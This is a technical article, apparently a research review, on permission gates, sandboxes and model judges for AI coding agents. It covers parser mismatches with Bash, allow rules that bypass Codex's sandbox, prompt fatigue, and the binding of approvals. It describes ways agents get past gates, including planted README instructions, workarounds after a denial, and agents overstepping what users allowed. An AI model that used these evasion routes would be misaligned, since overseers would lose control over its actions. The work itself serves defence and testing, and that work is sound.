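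A gate that stores only the word "ask" does not record whether the prompt came from a missing rule or from something else. In one of the eight agents that Li tested, a later allow rule could turn a required "ask" into an "allow". Li's design does not let any rule override a failed check. To follow that principle, a gate can store the reason with each verdict and let allow rules cancel only the prompts that come from missing rules.

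Extensions need the same restriction. A hook in Claude Code can block a call, force a prompt or skip one, but deny and ask rules still apply to a call that a hook has approved. Anthropic documents an exception for mods, which are user-installed add-ons. By default, a mod can't override a deny rule on a machine with company-managed settings or in a session with a Team or Enterprise login. Otherwise, it can approve a call that a deny rule refuses, so individual users can rely on their deny rules only if they trust the mods they have installed.

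By default, commands inside Claude Code's sandbox run without a prompt, even if the user has a rule to ask before every Bash command. A rule to ask before specific commands, such as `git push`, still applies. This default is reasonable if the user mainly feared damage to other files, but less so if they wanted to watch what the agent was doing.

### Failing closed and giving a reason

Claude Code asks the user about commands it can't fully parse, which works only if someone is there to answer. Its `dontAsk` mode, meant for unattended use, refuses calls instead of prompting. At least one of the agents Li tested instead allows any call that would have caused a prompt when it runs without a user.

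An automated judge can also fail to answer in time. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a Codex option that sends escalations to a second model instead of a person. Codex reports a timeout separately from a refusal and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. Otherwise, the agent might abandon a sound plan because of a slow server.

When the gate refuses a command, the agent needs a reason, or it can only guess at another wording. Codex rules can include a reason, and OpenAI recommends that a rule forbidding a command also name an alternative, such as `rg` in place of `grep`. When Auto-review refuses, Codex passes the reviewer's explanation to the agent, with an instruction not to pursue the same result by a workaround. The agent may continue only with a materially safer approach, and otherwise has to stop and ask.

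Explaining a refusal to the agent seems to work fairly well. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that, in OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of refusals. But an explanation also helps an agent that keeps looking for a way around the refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for alternative paths after a denial.

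Both companies therefore limit the number of attempts. Auto-review interrupts the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. Claude Code's auto mode asks a person to step in after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the process if nobody is there. A Codex user can overrule a refusal, but the approval covers only one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer still examines the retry.

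### CARE: adding up evidence

*CARE* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a gate that scores each command instead of looking for a matching rule. The gate first rewrites the command into a canonical form by removing wrappers, normalizing quotation marks and decoding encoded text. It does this in one pass, with fixed limits and without running anything. It also keeps the original words so that later checks can search both versions. The gate can look up symbolic links, but it doesn't receive the user's request or the conversation.

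CARE then parses the result with bashlex, a Python parser for Bash, and calculates four scores between 0 and 1.

| Score | What it measures | Sample values |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The kind of program, plus additions for risky options | Reading 0, writing locally 0.15, unknown program 0.35, network transfer 0.40, destruction 1 |
| Path | The most sensitive file involved, and whether the command reads or writes it | Project file 0, system settings 0.10 to read and 0.70 to write, stored credentials 0.85 for either |
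| Pattern | The strongest match among 139 known risky patterns | Depends on the rule's source and its author's confidence |
| Structure | The riskiest shell construction | Ordinary pipe 0.05, nested command 0.30, output sent to an interpreter 1 |

The total is a weighted sum:

score = 0.3 × meaning + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure.

CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15 and refuses one that scores 0.35 or more. A language model may decide the cases in between.

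In one of the researchers' examples, `rsync` copies a finished build to another machine. Network transfer gives a meaning score of 0.40, a pattern for transfers between machines gives 0.75, and the other two scores are 0. The total is

0.3 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.345,

which is barely short of a refusal. The judge recognized an ordinary deployment and allowed it.

A weighted sum can dilute a serious warning. A harmless reading program that opens a file of stored credentials scores only 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.255 if nothing else raises the total. No single score can bring the total to 0.35, because the largest weight is 0.3. CARE compensates with fixed conditions that refuse a command in the middle band without consulting the judge. These include any access to credentials, writing to a protected path, and a confident match with a pattern from a public catalogue. In the main test,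 the fixed conditions refused 94 of the 117 commands in the middle band, and the judge decided the other 23.

CARE fails closed less often than Claude Code. If CARE can't parse a command, it refuses only when the text contains high-risk words. But it also refuses if its judge's answer is unreadable, whereas two simpler model judges in the comparison treated an unreadable answer as permission.

### What CARE caught

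The main test had 549 commands, of which 220 were dangerous and 329 safe.

| | Full CARE | CARE without the judge | Model judge on every command |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 85.64% | 84.99% | 73.09% |
| Dangerous commands blocked (recall) | 75.91% | 75.91% | 67.27% |
| Safe commands blocked (false positives) | 0.91% | 1.82% | 11.25% |
| Mean time per command | 2.32 ms | 0.34 ms | 45.90 ms |

F1 combines recall with precision, the share of blocked commands that were really dangerous. A high F1 and a tiny false-positive rate can make a gate look safer than it is, and the number of missed commands follows from the two figures. CARE wrongly blocked 0.91% of 329 safe commands, which is 3. If it blocked T of the 220 dangerous ones, it missed 220 − T, and

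F1 = 2T / (2T + 3 + 220 − T) = 2T / (T + 223).

Setting this equal to 0.8564 gives T = 167. The other 53 of the 220 dangerous commands, about a quarter, got through. This matches the recall of 75.91% that Liu and colleagues report. The split they call balanced has more safe commands than dangerous ones, but equal numbers would give nearly the same answer.

Real sessions contain far fewer dangerous commands than the test did. Liu and colleagues estimate that if 1% of 10,000 commands were dangerous, full CARE would stop 76 of them, miss 24, and block about 90 harmless commands. More than half of its refusals would be false alarms.

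CARE's success comes mostly from its information about programs and files. In the version without the judge, removing the meaning score lowers F1 from 84.99% to 58.31%, and removing the path score lowers it to 68.04%. Removing the syntax analysis lowers F1 by less than two points. Most of the test commands were written plainly, so these results don't show that a gate can work without a parser when an attacker chooses the wording.

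Lowering the threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 in the version without the judge raises recall to 96.82%, but the gate blocks 23.10% of safe commands. An unknown program with no other warning sign scores 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105, so the gate allows it at the usual threshold of 0.15 but not at 0.10. This probably accounts for part of the large change in results. A gate with utility specifications would escalate an unknown program at either threshold.

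In a separate test, a language model wrote 600 commands in response to requests for attacks. Liu and colleagues ran each command in a Docker container and counted a harm if the gate allowed the command and it ran successfully. Without a gate, the harm rate was 74.83%. CARE lowered it to 37.33% without its judge but only to 52.50% with it, because the judge allowed many commands that the scores had flagged. The judge was the same model that wrote the commands, which the researchers suspect made it too lenient. A command can run successfully without doing the intended damage, so the figures are better for comparing gates than for estimating danger.

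In the main test, by contrast, the judge correctly changed three verdicts, all on harmless `rsync` transfers, but three is too few to establish an improvement. Operators who value safety over convenience would do better to refuse every command in the middle band.

### Rules, scores and model judges

A developer can read a rule, predict its verdicts and correct it after a mistake. Scores are harder to correct, because lowering the weight on patterns would fix the verdict on the `rsync` command but also lower the score of every other command that matches a pattern. However, a score can combine several weak signs into a refusal that none would justify alone, and it can help decide which of many doubtful commands a person should review. CARE's fixed conditions suggest that even a scoring gate needs rules for the strongest warnings.

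Static checks of either kind can't determine what the user wanted. A rule can detect that a command will delete a branch, but not whether the user asked for the deletion. Model judges can take the conversation into account. Claude Code's auto mode first uses a quick classifier that leans toward blocking, then a slower one that reasons about whatever the first flagged. In tests that Anthropic published in March 2026, the pair wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but then accepted weak evidence of the user's consent.

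Anthropic reports that by August, a version of auto mode blocked 89% of the planted commands in the experiment where paid testers had refused 13.6%. OpenAI's reviewer correctly refused 90.3% of synthetic cases of overstepping, but people testing it could still mislead it into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues say the system "sacrifices determinism for expressivity" and expect no guarantees from it. In Li's comparison, 6 of 90 attacks succeeded under a model judge and none under ShellPlan, but agents completed more of their legitimate tasks under the model judge.

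The companies disagree about what information a judge should receive. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the results of its tools, leaving the user's messages and the agent's actions, so that neither the agent's arguments nor text planted in a web page can reach the judge directly. OpenAI's reviewer also receives tool outputs and the agent's visible updates, which give it more context but also expose it to more text that an attacker may have written. When Anthropic tried including this material, its judge did worse on the cases where the agent overstepped.

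CARE's judge gets the command and the scores but not the user's request, so it can't judge the command against that request, which is the main advantage of using a model. Its poor results in the Docker test are therefore less surprising, and they are weak evidence against judges that are given the request.

A sensible arrangement is to let rules decide whatever the developer can state exactly and leave the rest to a judge. In Claude Code's auto mode, the judge is a classifier. Deny and ask rules apply before it, and a narrow allow rule lets a command skip it. Claude Code temporarily sets aside allow rules broad enough to let any code run, such as one for every Python command, because otherwise the commands that can do the most harm would never reach the classifier.

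### The cost of asking

Asking the user about every doubtful command is safe only if the user reads the prompts. In the same March article, Anthropic reported that users accept 93% of them, and its August figure was 97%.

The experiment with planted commands gives a better idea of the cost than these approval rates do, because the testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% to about 5% over a long session. Suppose one gate asks rarely, so its reviewer stays at 17%, but escalates only a share a of dangerous commands and allows the rest. Another escalates every command and wears its reviewer down to 5%. The first stops more dangerous commands if

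0.17 × a > 0.05,

that is, if a is above about 0.29. A gate could overlook 70% of dangerous commands and still match one that asked about everything. Developers protecting their own machines may well be more careful than paid testers, so the exact number means little. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches the same general conclusion with a more detailed model of tiring reviewers, though it didn't test the model on people.

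Frequent prompts also lead users to turn the checks off. According to Anthropic's August article, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of 290 reports of problems with agents and files. A long series of approvals does not prove that a user trusts a command. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that it may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A gate that created a permanent rule after ten hurried approvals could keep allowing a command the user had approved by mistake.

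OpenAI advises users who see too many reviews to adjust the sandbox and add narrow rules, such as one for `cargo test`, before making the reviewer more lenient. In its illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Canonicalization also reduces prompts, because it lets a narrow rule match every spelling of a harmless command without permitting anything new.

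### What a prompt should show

The prompts that remain should give the reviewer enough information to make a judgment. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most production prompts show a raw command on a single line, the format that gives the reviewer the least information. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of its permission prompts. This difference suggests that people read a description of the work more critically than a line of shell, although they may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

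For the search of the Markdown files, a gate with a canonical record could show this:

- **Requested:** `cd docs && timeout 30 grep -n "TO DO" *.md > ../todo.txt`
- **Reads:** Markdown files in `/home/ana/project/docs`
- **Replaces:** `/home/ana/project/todo.txt`
- **Can you undo it?** No, there is no saved copy
- **Reason for asking:** The command replaces an existing file

The resolved paths show where the command will act. The text alone can hide this, as it did when coding assistants displayed only the name of a symbolic link. The reviewer also needs the original text because the gate may have misread it. If the text contains two redirections and the record lists one file, an attentive reviewer who sees both can notice the mistake instead of approving it. The line about undoing the action follows a suggestion in *Let the Agent Do It?*.

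Some commands will have unknown effects even after canonicalization. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but can run any code in the script. The approval prompt for such a command should list its effects as unknown. A short description by the agent may help, but the prompt should label it as the agent's own, since an agent that has misunderstood the task will also describe the command wrongly.

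A prompt needs to show the most detail when it offers permanent approval, because nobody will see the later requests that approval covers. Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything that option would allow.

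## Testing whether the gate and the shell agree

A gate's verdict and approval prompt are only as accurate as its interpretation of the command. Reviewing the gate's code may not reveal a misinterpretation, because the mistake is a difference between how the gate and the shell interpret the command. Differential testing looks for such differences by giving two programs the same input and comparing the results.

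### One command, two programs

Developers often use this method on programs that do the same job. For example, the tests for Bashkit, an open-source library that runs Bash scripts without Bash, generate random valid scripts, run each one in Bashkit and in real Bash, and compare the output. A gate returns a verdict instead of running the script, so a test has to compare that verdict with the shell's effects. ParseGap, Li's testing framework, does this in three steps:

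1. Give the command to the gate, exactly as the vendor ships it, and record the verdict.
2. Run the same command with GNU Bash 5.2 in an isolated container without a network, and record which programs start and which files change.
3. Compare those effects with the policy, and count a false allow if the gate permitted a command that broke it.

Suppose the policy permits only reading, and the command is `cd docs && timeout 30 grep -n "TO DO" *.md > ../todo.txt`. Running it in the container starts `timeout`, then `grep`, and creates a new file called `todo.txt`, so the gate makes a mistake if it allows the command instead of asking for approval. Asking about `grep -n TODO notes.txt` would be unnecessary because that command changes nothing.

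Running a command in Bash shows what it does, so the tester doesn't have to guess how the gate might misread it. But the result holds only for the files in the container. A command that would overwrite a file may do nothing if the file is missing, and the test would then count it as harmless. Each test therefore has to start from the same prepared files. Li's attack counts include only inputs that produce the prohibited effect.

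Comparing files before and after a run can miss effects. Jing's comparison missed some because it left out the folder with the experiment's log. Li also used `strace`, a Linux tool that logs a program's requests to the operating system, including every attempt to start another program. Exit codes are a poor substitute for either method, since many failed runs in *QuoteBench*, by Li and colleagues, still returned a success code.

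Tests also need to use the real shell. GitHub's *Bash Command Parser Specification* describes how to generate tests for the parser behind the permission handler in its Copilot software kit. GitHub derived the draft from the current parser's behavior and existing tests. Such a specification can help show that a new version behaves like the old one, but it may include the old parser's mistakes. Running Bash on the same inputs would expose them.

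### Measuring the errors

A gate that refuses everything never makes a false allow, and one that allows everything never causes a needless prompt. A test therefore needs separate measures for the two kinds of error:

false-allow rate = inputs allowed despite a prohibited effect / all inputs with a prohibited effect

escalation rate = harmless inputs escalated or refused / all harmless inputs

Combining them into one accuracy score would make the result depend on how many attacks the tester included.

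The third measure is output agreement, the share of commands that produce the same printed text, error messages and exit code when run by the gate and by Bash. It matters for a gate that runs approved commands itself instead of passing them to Bash, since such a gate could be safe and still give the agent wrong results. The comparison needs some tolerance because, for example, a search program that works on several files in parallel may print the same lines in a different order each time.

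The tester should define what counts as a prohibited effect before seeing any results. For example, `git status` can update the repository's index file, even though it looks like a read-only command. Allowing it is a false allow under a literal read-only policy, although few developers would want a prompt for it. Li reports results on real agent sessions both with and without such side effects.

### Where eight agents disagreed with Bash

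ParseGap, published in November 2026, tested Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, Mistral Vibe, OpenCode, Qwen Code, Cline, Roo Code and Continue. Li left out closed-source tools whose terms prohibit automated benchmarking. The tests found 17 root causes:

| Where the fault lies | Root causes |
|---|---|
| The gate's parser finds different commands or words than Bash | 7 |
| A later rule overrides a required prompt | 1 |
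| The gate overlooks the effect of an argument, a variable assignment or a redirection | 5 |
| The sandbox or the check for dangerous commands doesn't cover the request | 2 |
| The agent allows too much by default when no user is present | 2 |

The defect in tree-sitter-bash affects Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI. Their gates miss a command that Bash runs, so even an explicit deny rule for that command has no effect. The agent with the rule-order fault detected the commands that needed a prompt but allowed 21 of 33 cases in a set that replays known vulnerabilities.

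The utility faults were the most widespread. Of Li's 55 commands in which a permitted inspection program has a prohibited effect, Continue allowed 9, Mistral Vibe allowed 20, and the other six agents each allowed between 39 and 47. In 18 of the 55, the inspection program starts another program. Mistral Vibe allowed 7 of those, and the same six agents each allowed between 8 and 16. An early version of ShellPlan that lacked utility specifications allowed 32 of the 55.

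To check that the faults matter in the complete products, Li had two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, issue the commands through all eight agents. All 16 combinations of model and agent produced at least one prohibited effect. Seven agents had restrictions that should have prevented this, but the effect occurred in 56 of 66 trials of those restrictions. All 56 control trials gave the expected result, so the gates were switched on.

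When a trial failed to produce the effect, the gate usually wasn't the reason. DeepSeek's model had 12 such trials across all configurations, and in nine of them it never called the shell. A vendor's gate blocked the command in only one. The trials show that the effect is possible but don't measure how often it occurs, because Li directly asked the models to run the commands. In a smaller test with OpenCode and Roo Code, the instructions came from a planted README file instead, and 12 of 18 trials still produced the effect.

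Li notified the active vendors and the maintainers of tree-sitter-bash on 22 November 2026 and is withholding the triggering inputs for 90 days, until 20 February 2027. None of the vendors seems to have responded publicly by early December, which is not unusual at this stage. OpenAI released a new version of Codex two days after the notice, but the main changes listed in oaoage's *Codex CLI 0.172.0* (2026) don't concern allow rules. Continue and Roo Code are now both archived, so neither is likely to be fixed.

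### An allow rule that turns off the sandbox

One of the Codex findings concerns what the read-only setting means. Li first tested the read-only sandbox alone, and it prevented every lasting file change. Li then kept the setting but added allow rules for common inspection programs.

| Test set | Violations with the read-only sandbox alone | Violations after adding allow rules |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed vulnerabilities | 0 of 33 | 7 of 33 |
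| Inspection programs with prohibited effects | 0 of 55 | 39 of 55 |
| Changes to project files | 0 of 28 | 15 of 28 |

Codex didn't use the sandbox for commands that matched an allow rule, so the sandbox hadn't failed. In the live trials, Li confirmed that no sandbox process started for these commands.

Li considers this a defect and reported it to OpenAI. But OpenAI documents the same behavior in its guide to rules, where `allow` means "Run the command outside the sandbox without prompting." OpenAI also recommends rules for workflows that need a specific exception to the sandbox. In a May article about its own use of Codex, OpenAI (2026) says it lets common harmless commands run this way. Its sample rules cover commands for viewing proposed changes on GitHub and for inspecting computing clusters.

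Those commands need a network connection, which a sandbox may block, so it makes sense to run them outside it. Running a program that only searches local files outside the sandbox has no benefit, and it removes the protection that would have stopped a harmful option. Codex's behavior matches its documentation, but a developer who selects a read-only sandbox could easily assume that it applies to every command. Even OpenAI's sample configuration describes its list of permitted sandbox modes as requiring Codex "to operate inside the sandbox", although the sample rules in the same article make exceptions.

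Separate settings for skipping the prompt and leaving the sandbox would remove the confusion. Until Codex has them, it is safer to write allow rules only for commands that need to leave the sandbox. Other local commands can run inside it, usually without a prompt. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) also describes a `codex sandbox` command that runs other programs under the sandbox's limits. This could help a tester check the sandbox separately from the rules.

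Codex's other sandbox mode lets the agent write in the project folder. In Li's tests, it blocked changes elsewhere and protected Git's own files but allowed ordinary edits. Codex's built-in check for dangerous commands classified as safe 27 of 28 commands that changed or deleted project files. The sandbox permits most of those changes by design, so neither layer reliably protects work that the developer hasn't saved elsewhere.

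### Needless prompts and false allows

Li compared the gates on ordinary commands, 161 that only read and 316 that did something else. The policy permitted only reading, so a gate should have allowed the first group and escalated the second. Codex escalated 37 of the 161 read-only commands (22.98%), which is equivalent to about 230 prompts per 1,000.

| Gate | Read-only commands escalated | Prompts per 1,000 read-only commands | Other commands allowed, of 316 |
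|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 2.48% | 25 | 48 |
| Gemini CLI | 3.73% | 37 | 39 |
| Continue | 11.18% | 112 | 18 |
| Mistral Vibe | 17.39% | 174 | 2 |
| Codex CLI | 22.98% | 230 | 2 |

Gates that prompted for approval less often generally allowed more of the 316 commands. However, Codex prompted more often than Mistral Vibe and allowed at least as many, so more prompts don't always make a gate safer. Most of the 316 commands are part of normal work rather than attacks, but under a read-only policy a person should have seen them first.

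In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused fewer dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts. Needless prompts alone would reach 50 after about 218 read-only commands with Codex's rules and about 1,340 with Gemini CLI's.

Real work also includes commands that should cause a prompt. If a fifth of an agent's commands aren't read-only, Codex would prompt the user about 383 times per 1,000 commands, and about 184 of those prompts would be needless. Gemini CLI would prompt the user about 205 times, with 30 needless prompts, but would let through about 25 commands without a prompt when it should have shown one.

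These figures apply only to the policy tested. When Codex has no rules, it relies on the sandbox, so its built-in check escalated none of the harmless commands. Trębacz and colleagues published an illustrative sample from OpenAI in which manual approval would have interrupted the user 72 times per 1,000 actions.

The escalation rate also depends on the mix of commands. When Li replayed commands from 60 recorded agent sessions, Continue escalated 384 of 564 read-only steps, or 681 per 1,000. On the separate list of 161 commands, its rate was 112 per 1,000. A developer choosing a gate should therefore measure escalations on commands from their own agent.

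### Whether the agent can finish its work

An escalation rate doesn't measure how much work goes unfinished, because the agent may find another way to do the task. Li gave ten models nine attack tasks and ten harmless ones, with nobody present to answer prompts. Without a gate, 62 of the 90 attack runs succeeded, and the agents finished 93 of the 100 harmless runs. With Roo Code's gate, 56 attacks succeeded and the agents finished 84 harmless runs, so the gate prevented six attacks but also nine harmless completions.

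A larger test used 25 attack tasks with each model. Without a gate, 146 of 250 attacks succeeded, compared with 138 with Roo Code's gate, 129 with Cline's and 39 with OpenCode's. All 39 of OpenCode's failures came from one kind of gap, so fixing it would have improved the result more than many small changes to the rules.

*Permission Denied* provides more evidence on the cost of strict policies, although it tested limits enforced by the operating system rather than a command gate. Its researchers ran 12 combinations of model and harness on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work. The strictest policy restricted the network, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. Every combination completed fewer tasks and cost more to run:

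| Agent | Change in success rate | Change in cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | −7.1 points | +167.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −18.0 points | +16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −18.3 points | +21.4% |

Grok lost the fewest tasks of the 12 but had by far the largest increase in cost. With three trials per task and no confidence intervals, the small differences between agents mean little.

Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under the policy. On the other 82, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. More runs hit the time limit (16.4%, up from 12.0%) or ended with a wrong solution (15.5%, up from 12.8%), but the agents rarely stopped early. The researchers read 200 restricted runs of two tasks and attributed almost all of the extra cost to workarounds, such as building a set of tools from source because the agent couldn't download it.

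The researchers could predict most of the drop in success rate before running an agent by checking whether each task's reference solution still worked under the policy. It did for 50 tasks, and the agents' success rate on those barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. For the other 32, the researchers had to write a new solution that complied with the policy, and the success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. Someone building a gate can similarly run known solutions through it and see what it escalates.

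The loss may be a different size with a gate. The agents in *Permission Denied* saw only ordinary error messages, whereas a gate can explain why it refused a command and suggest a permitted one.

### What a test without failures shows

ShellPlan stopped all 90 attack runs in Li's benchmark, but its true failure rate could still be above zero. Suppose a gate makes no mistakes in n random, independent trials. The Wilson interval, a standard statistical method, includes every failure rate p for which the observed rate of zero is within z standard errors:

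p ≤ z × √(p(1 − p) / n).

Squaring both sides and solving for p gives

p ≤ z² / (n + z²).

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96 and z² is about 3.84. With 90 trials, the limit is 3.84 / 93.84, or about 4.1%. A gate that failed 4.1% of the time would still have about a 2% chance of passing all 90 trials. To lower the limit to 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,840 trials without a failure.

The 90 runs behind Li's reported 4.1% limit weren't fully independent. They were nine attacks, each tried with ten models, and different models may well have issued the same command for the same attack. If the model made no difference, there would effectively be nine trials, and the limit would be about 30%.

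The formula also assumes that the trials are a random sample of the inputs the gate will face, which hand-picked attacks are not. They cover only the ideas the tester had, while an attacker looks for one the tester missed and can then use it repeatedly. If the builder has already corrected the gate until it passes every attack in the set, zero failures are guaranteed and give little evidence of how the gate handles other inputs. Testing more attacks of the same kinds would lower the calculated limit without making the gate any safer.

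Failure rates on hand-picked sets depend heavily on which commands are in them. With the same rules, Codex allowed 2.1% of one set of 968 attacks and 70.9% of the 55 commands that tested inspection programs. Neither figure estimates how often Codex fails in use. But even one reproducible false allow proves that a fault exists, so the number of root causes is more informative than the rates.

Random scripts like Bashkit's can bound how often the gate and the shell disagree, but only for scripts from the same generator. A random sample of an agent's past commands can bound the disagreement rate for similar future work. Neither bound applies when an attacker chooses the input.

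### Keeping the tests

A regression suite is a set of tests that developers rerun after every change to check that old faults haven't returned. For a gate, it should include past vulnerabilities, harmless commands and recorded agent sessions.

Past vulnerabilities are useful as tests even when they come from other products. Every gate with a published rate allowed some of Li's 33 replayed cases. Gemini CLI and OpenCode each allowed 10, Codex 7, Mistral Vibe 4 and Continue 2. The tests can be harmless, because creating an empty marker file is enough to show that a forbidden command ran.

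Each of these tests should fail on the last version before the repair and pass on the repaired one. Otherwise, it may not be testing the fault. Advisories such as those Cornelißen collected usually give the version numbers needed for this check. Variations on each case are also worth adding, because a repaired parser may still have other mismatches. Mistral Vibe fixed one parser mismatch in version 2.25.4, and Li found a different one in version 3.1.4.

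The harmless commands keep repairs from making the gate too strict. Whenever a user reports a needless prompt, the builder can add the command that triggered it to the suite with the correct verdict. Codex supports a simple form of this testing. According to OpenAI, a rule's author can list commands that it should and shouldn't match, and Codex checks these examples when it loads the rule. The command `codex execpolicy check` shows the verdict on any other command and the rules that produced it. Both features test only whether the rules match as intended, so a rule can pass every example and still permit a program with a harmful option.

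Replaying recorded sessions tests commands in their real context. Li's 60 sessions came from agents working on 24 repositories and contained 1,457 shell commands. Li replayed the commands in order in their original environments, since a command's effect can depend on the ones before it. The replay reproduced 97.3% of the recorded exit codes that Li could check, but only 80.8% of the recorded outputs. A suite should therefore compare the gate with a fresh run of Bash in the same state, not with the recording.

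Gates that performed very differently on attacks can look almost the same on these sessions. Codex made 9 false allows among the 342 commands it allowed, Gemini CLI 9 among 350 and Roo Code 9 among 353. Excluding accepted side effects such as Git's index updates, each made four false allows, all of them edits that an explicit deny rule would have stopped. OpenCode made 64 among 542 by the same count. Testing only ordinary sessions would have hidden most of the faults in the first three gates.

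The builder should rerun the suite after any update to the harness, the parser, Bash or a permitted program, since each can change how the gate or the shell handles a command. Mutation testing, as in Jing's experiment, can then check the suite itself.

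## Running exactly what was approved

Tests can reveal a parser mismatch, but they can't prove that none remain. A builder can also prevent mismatches by changing what the harness runs after approval. Most harnesses pass the original string to Bash, so even a perfect parse doesn't affect what happens after the command is approved.

If s is the command string and p is the structure that the gate built from it, the usual arrangement is

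verdict = rules(p), effect = Bash(s, σ′),

where σ′ is the state of the machine when the command runs. A harness that keeps p and runs it has

verdict = rules(p), effect = run(p, σ′).

With only one parse, the gate and the executor can't interpret the syntax differently. But the state at execution, σ′, may differ from the state the gate checked, for example because someone has replaced a file since then. The builder therefore has to keep the request fixed and make sure the names in it still refer to the same files.

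| Repair | What runs | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Regenerate a quoted command | A new string, which a shell parses | Faulty quoting, or a later layer that changes the quotation marks |
| Bind the approval to exact arguments and files | The stored request, if nothing bound to it has changed | Anything the approval doesn't record |
| Execute the checked structure | The approved argument lists | Differences between the gate's version of a shell feature and Bash's |

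### Writing the command out again

The gate can write a new command from its parse, with every argument in single quotation marks. Bash leaves all characters between such marks unchanged. If the folder `docs` contains `guide.md` and `setup.md`, then `grep -n "TO DO" docs/*.md` becomes:

`'/usr/bin/grep' '-n' 'TO DO' 'docs/guide.md' 'docs/setup.md'`

Bash still parses this line, but there are no variables, wildcards or nested commands left to expand. The gate has to expand the wildcard before quoting it, because `'docs/*.md'` would refer to a single file with an asterisk in its name. It also has to escape any apostrophe inside an argument, which would otherwise end the quoted text.

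OpenClaw does something similar for a short list of text filters, such as `head` and `wc`. When they run, it makes the shell treat their arguments as literal text, without expanding variables or wildcards. These filters may process only text that another program sends them, and OpenClaw rejects any file names in their arguments. If the shell expanded wildcards, one could pass that check and then turn into file names.

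Regenerating the command is useful when the destination can only receive a string, as with a remote machine over SSH. But the string must be escaped correctly for each layer that handles it. The losses in *QuoteBench* came from a single layer where correct escaping was missing.

### Binding the approval to arguments and files

A command's meaning can also change between the check and the moment it runs. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) fault. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 tasks that require an agent to make at least two tool calls. They judged 56 vulnerable because a later call assumes that something an earlier call read hasn't changed. In their test with Slack tools, an average of 1.7 seconds passed between two such calls. Fusing the calls into one operation cut this to 0.07 seconds, which greatly shortens an attacker's opportunity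 but doesn't eliminate it.

Waiting for a person's approval leaves a much longer gap than a few seconds. OpenClaw's approval requests stay open for 30 minutes by default, and a file in the project could change during that time. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and traced many of the problems they describe to four root causes, one of which is that "authorization is checked once and trusted forever."

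To prevent this, the harness can record exactly what the person approved and compare it with what is about to run. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, a command for a connected machine goes through these steps:

1. OpenClaw prepares a plan with the working folder, the exact argument list, any environment variables and, where applicable, the path of the program file.
2. If the command runs a script, OpenClaw tries to bind the approval to that file as well.
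3. The approval record stores the plan.
4. After approval, OpenClaw runs the stored plan. It rejects the run if the caller has meanwhile changed the command, the folder or the session, or if the bound script has changed.

OpenClaw developed this list partly by fixing faults. OSV's *GHSA-hwpq-rrpf-pgcq* (2026) describes approvals that identified a command by its displayed text, although OpenClaw ran the original argument list, which could differ. In GitLab's *GHSA-q399-23r3-hfx4* (2026), the approval covered a program's name but not the file it resolved to. In GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026), it covered a script's name but not its contents. OpenClaw then began tracking scripts, but only for a fixed set of interpreters, and OSV records a further fix for the rest. All four faults date from around March 2026.

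An approval's record works like a canonical form, so if it omits a detail that matters, a single approval covers two different commands. OpenClaw now refuses to create an approval for an interpreter command unless it can identify exactly one local file to bind, and it recommends a sandbox for many of the commands this excludes. OpenClaw calls the binding best-effort, and a script can indeed load other files that the approval doesn't mention.

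Other systems bind approvals more narrowly. Anthropic says that when Claude Code's file tools open a file, they confirm that the path still leads to the location the permission check approved. Jing's gate issues a single-use credential that covers the arguments, the file's contents and the numbers Linux uses to identify the file.

Binding approval to an exact argument list doesn't correct a misreading of the command. If the list consists of `bash`, `-c` and a string, the harness can guarantee that the string hasn't changed, but Bash will still parse it and may interpret it differently than the policy check did.

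### Starting programs without a shell

Linux starts a program with the `execve` system call, which takes the path of a program file and a list of arguments. The arguments are already separate, so the operating system does not interpret quotation marks. A gate that has worked out the argument list can pass it to `execve` directly. The gate then has to do everything else that Bash would have done, including expanding wildcards, connecting pipes and opening files for redirections.

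Direct execution loses its advantage if the program it starts is a shell. OSV's *CVE-2026-55581* (2026) describes a tool server whose default list of permitted programs included Bash, so checking the program's name did very little to limit which commands could run.

OpenAI has tried keeping Bash and moving the check instead. Socket's *@openai/codex-shell-tool-mcp* documents an experimental package with a modified Bash that requests a verdict before starting each program. This is close to an AMSI for the shell, with the same risk of blocking a command line after part of it has run. Bash makes the request after it has finished expansion and found the program file, so aliases, functions and an unexpected search path can't cause the gate to check the wrong program. Built-in commands and redirections don't start a program, however, so only the sandbox limits them. As in the ordinary Codex CLI,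 a program that matches an allow rule runs outside the sandbox.

### ShellPlan, step by step

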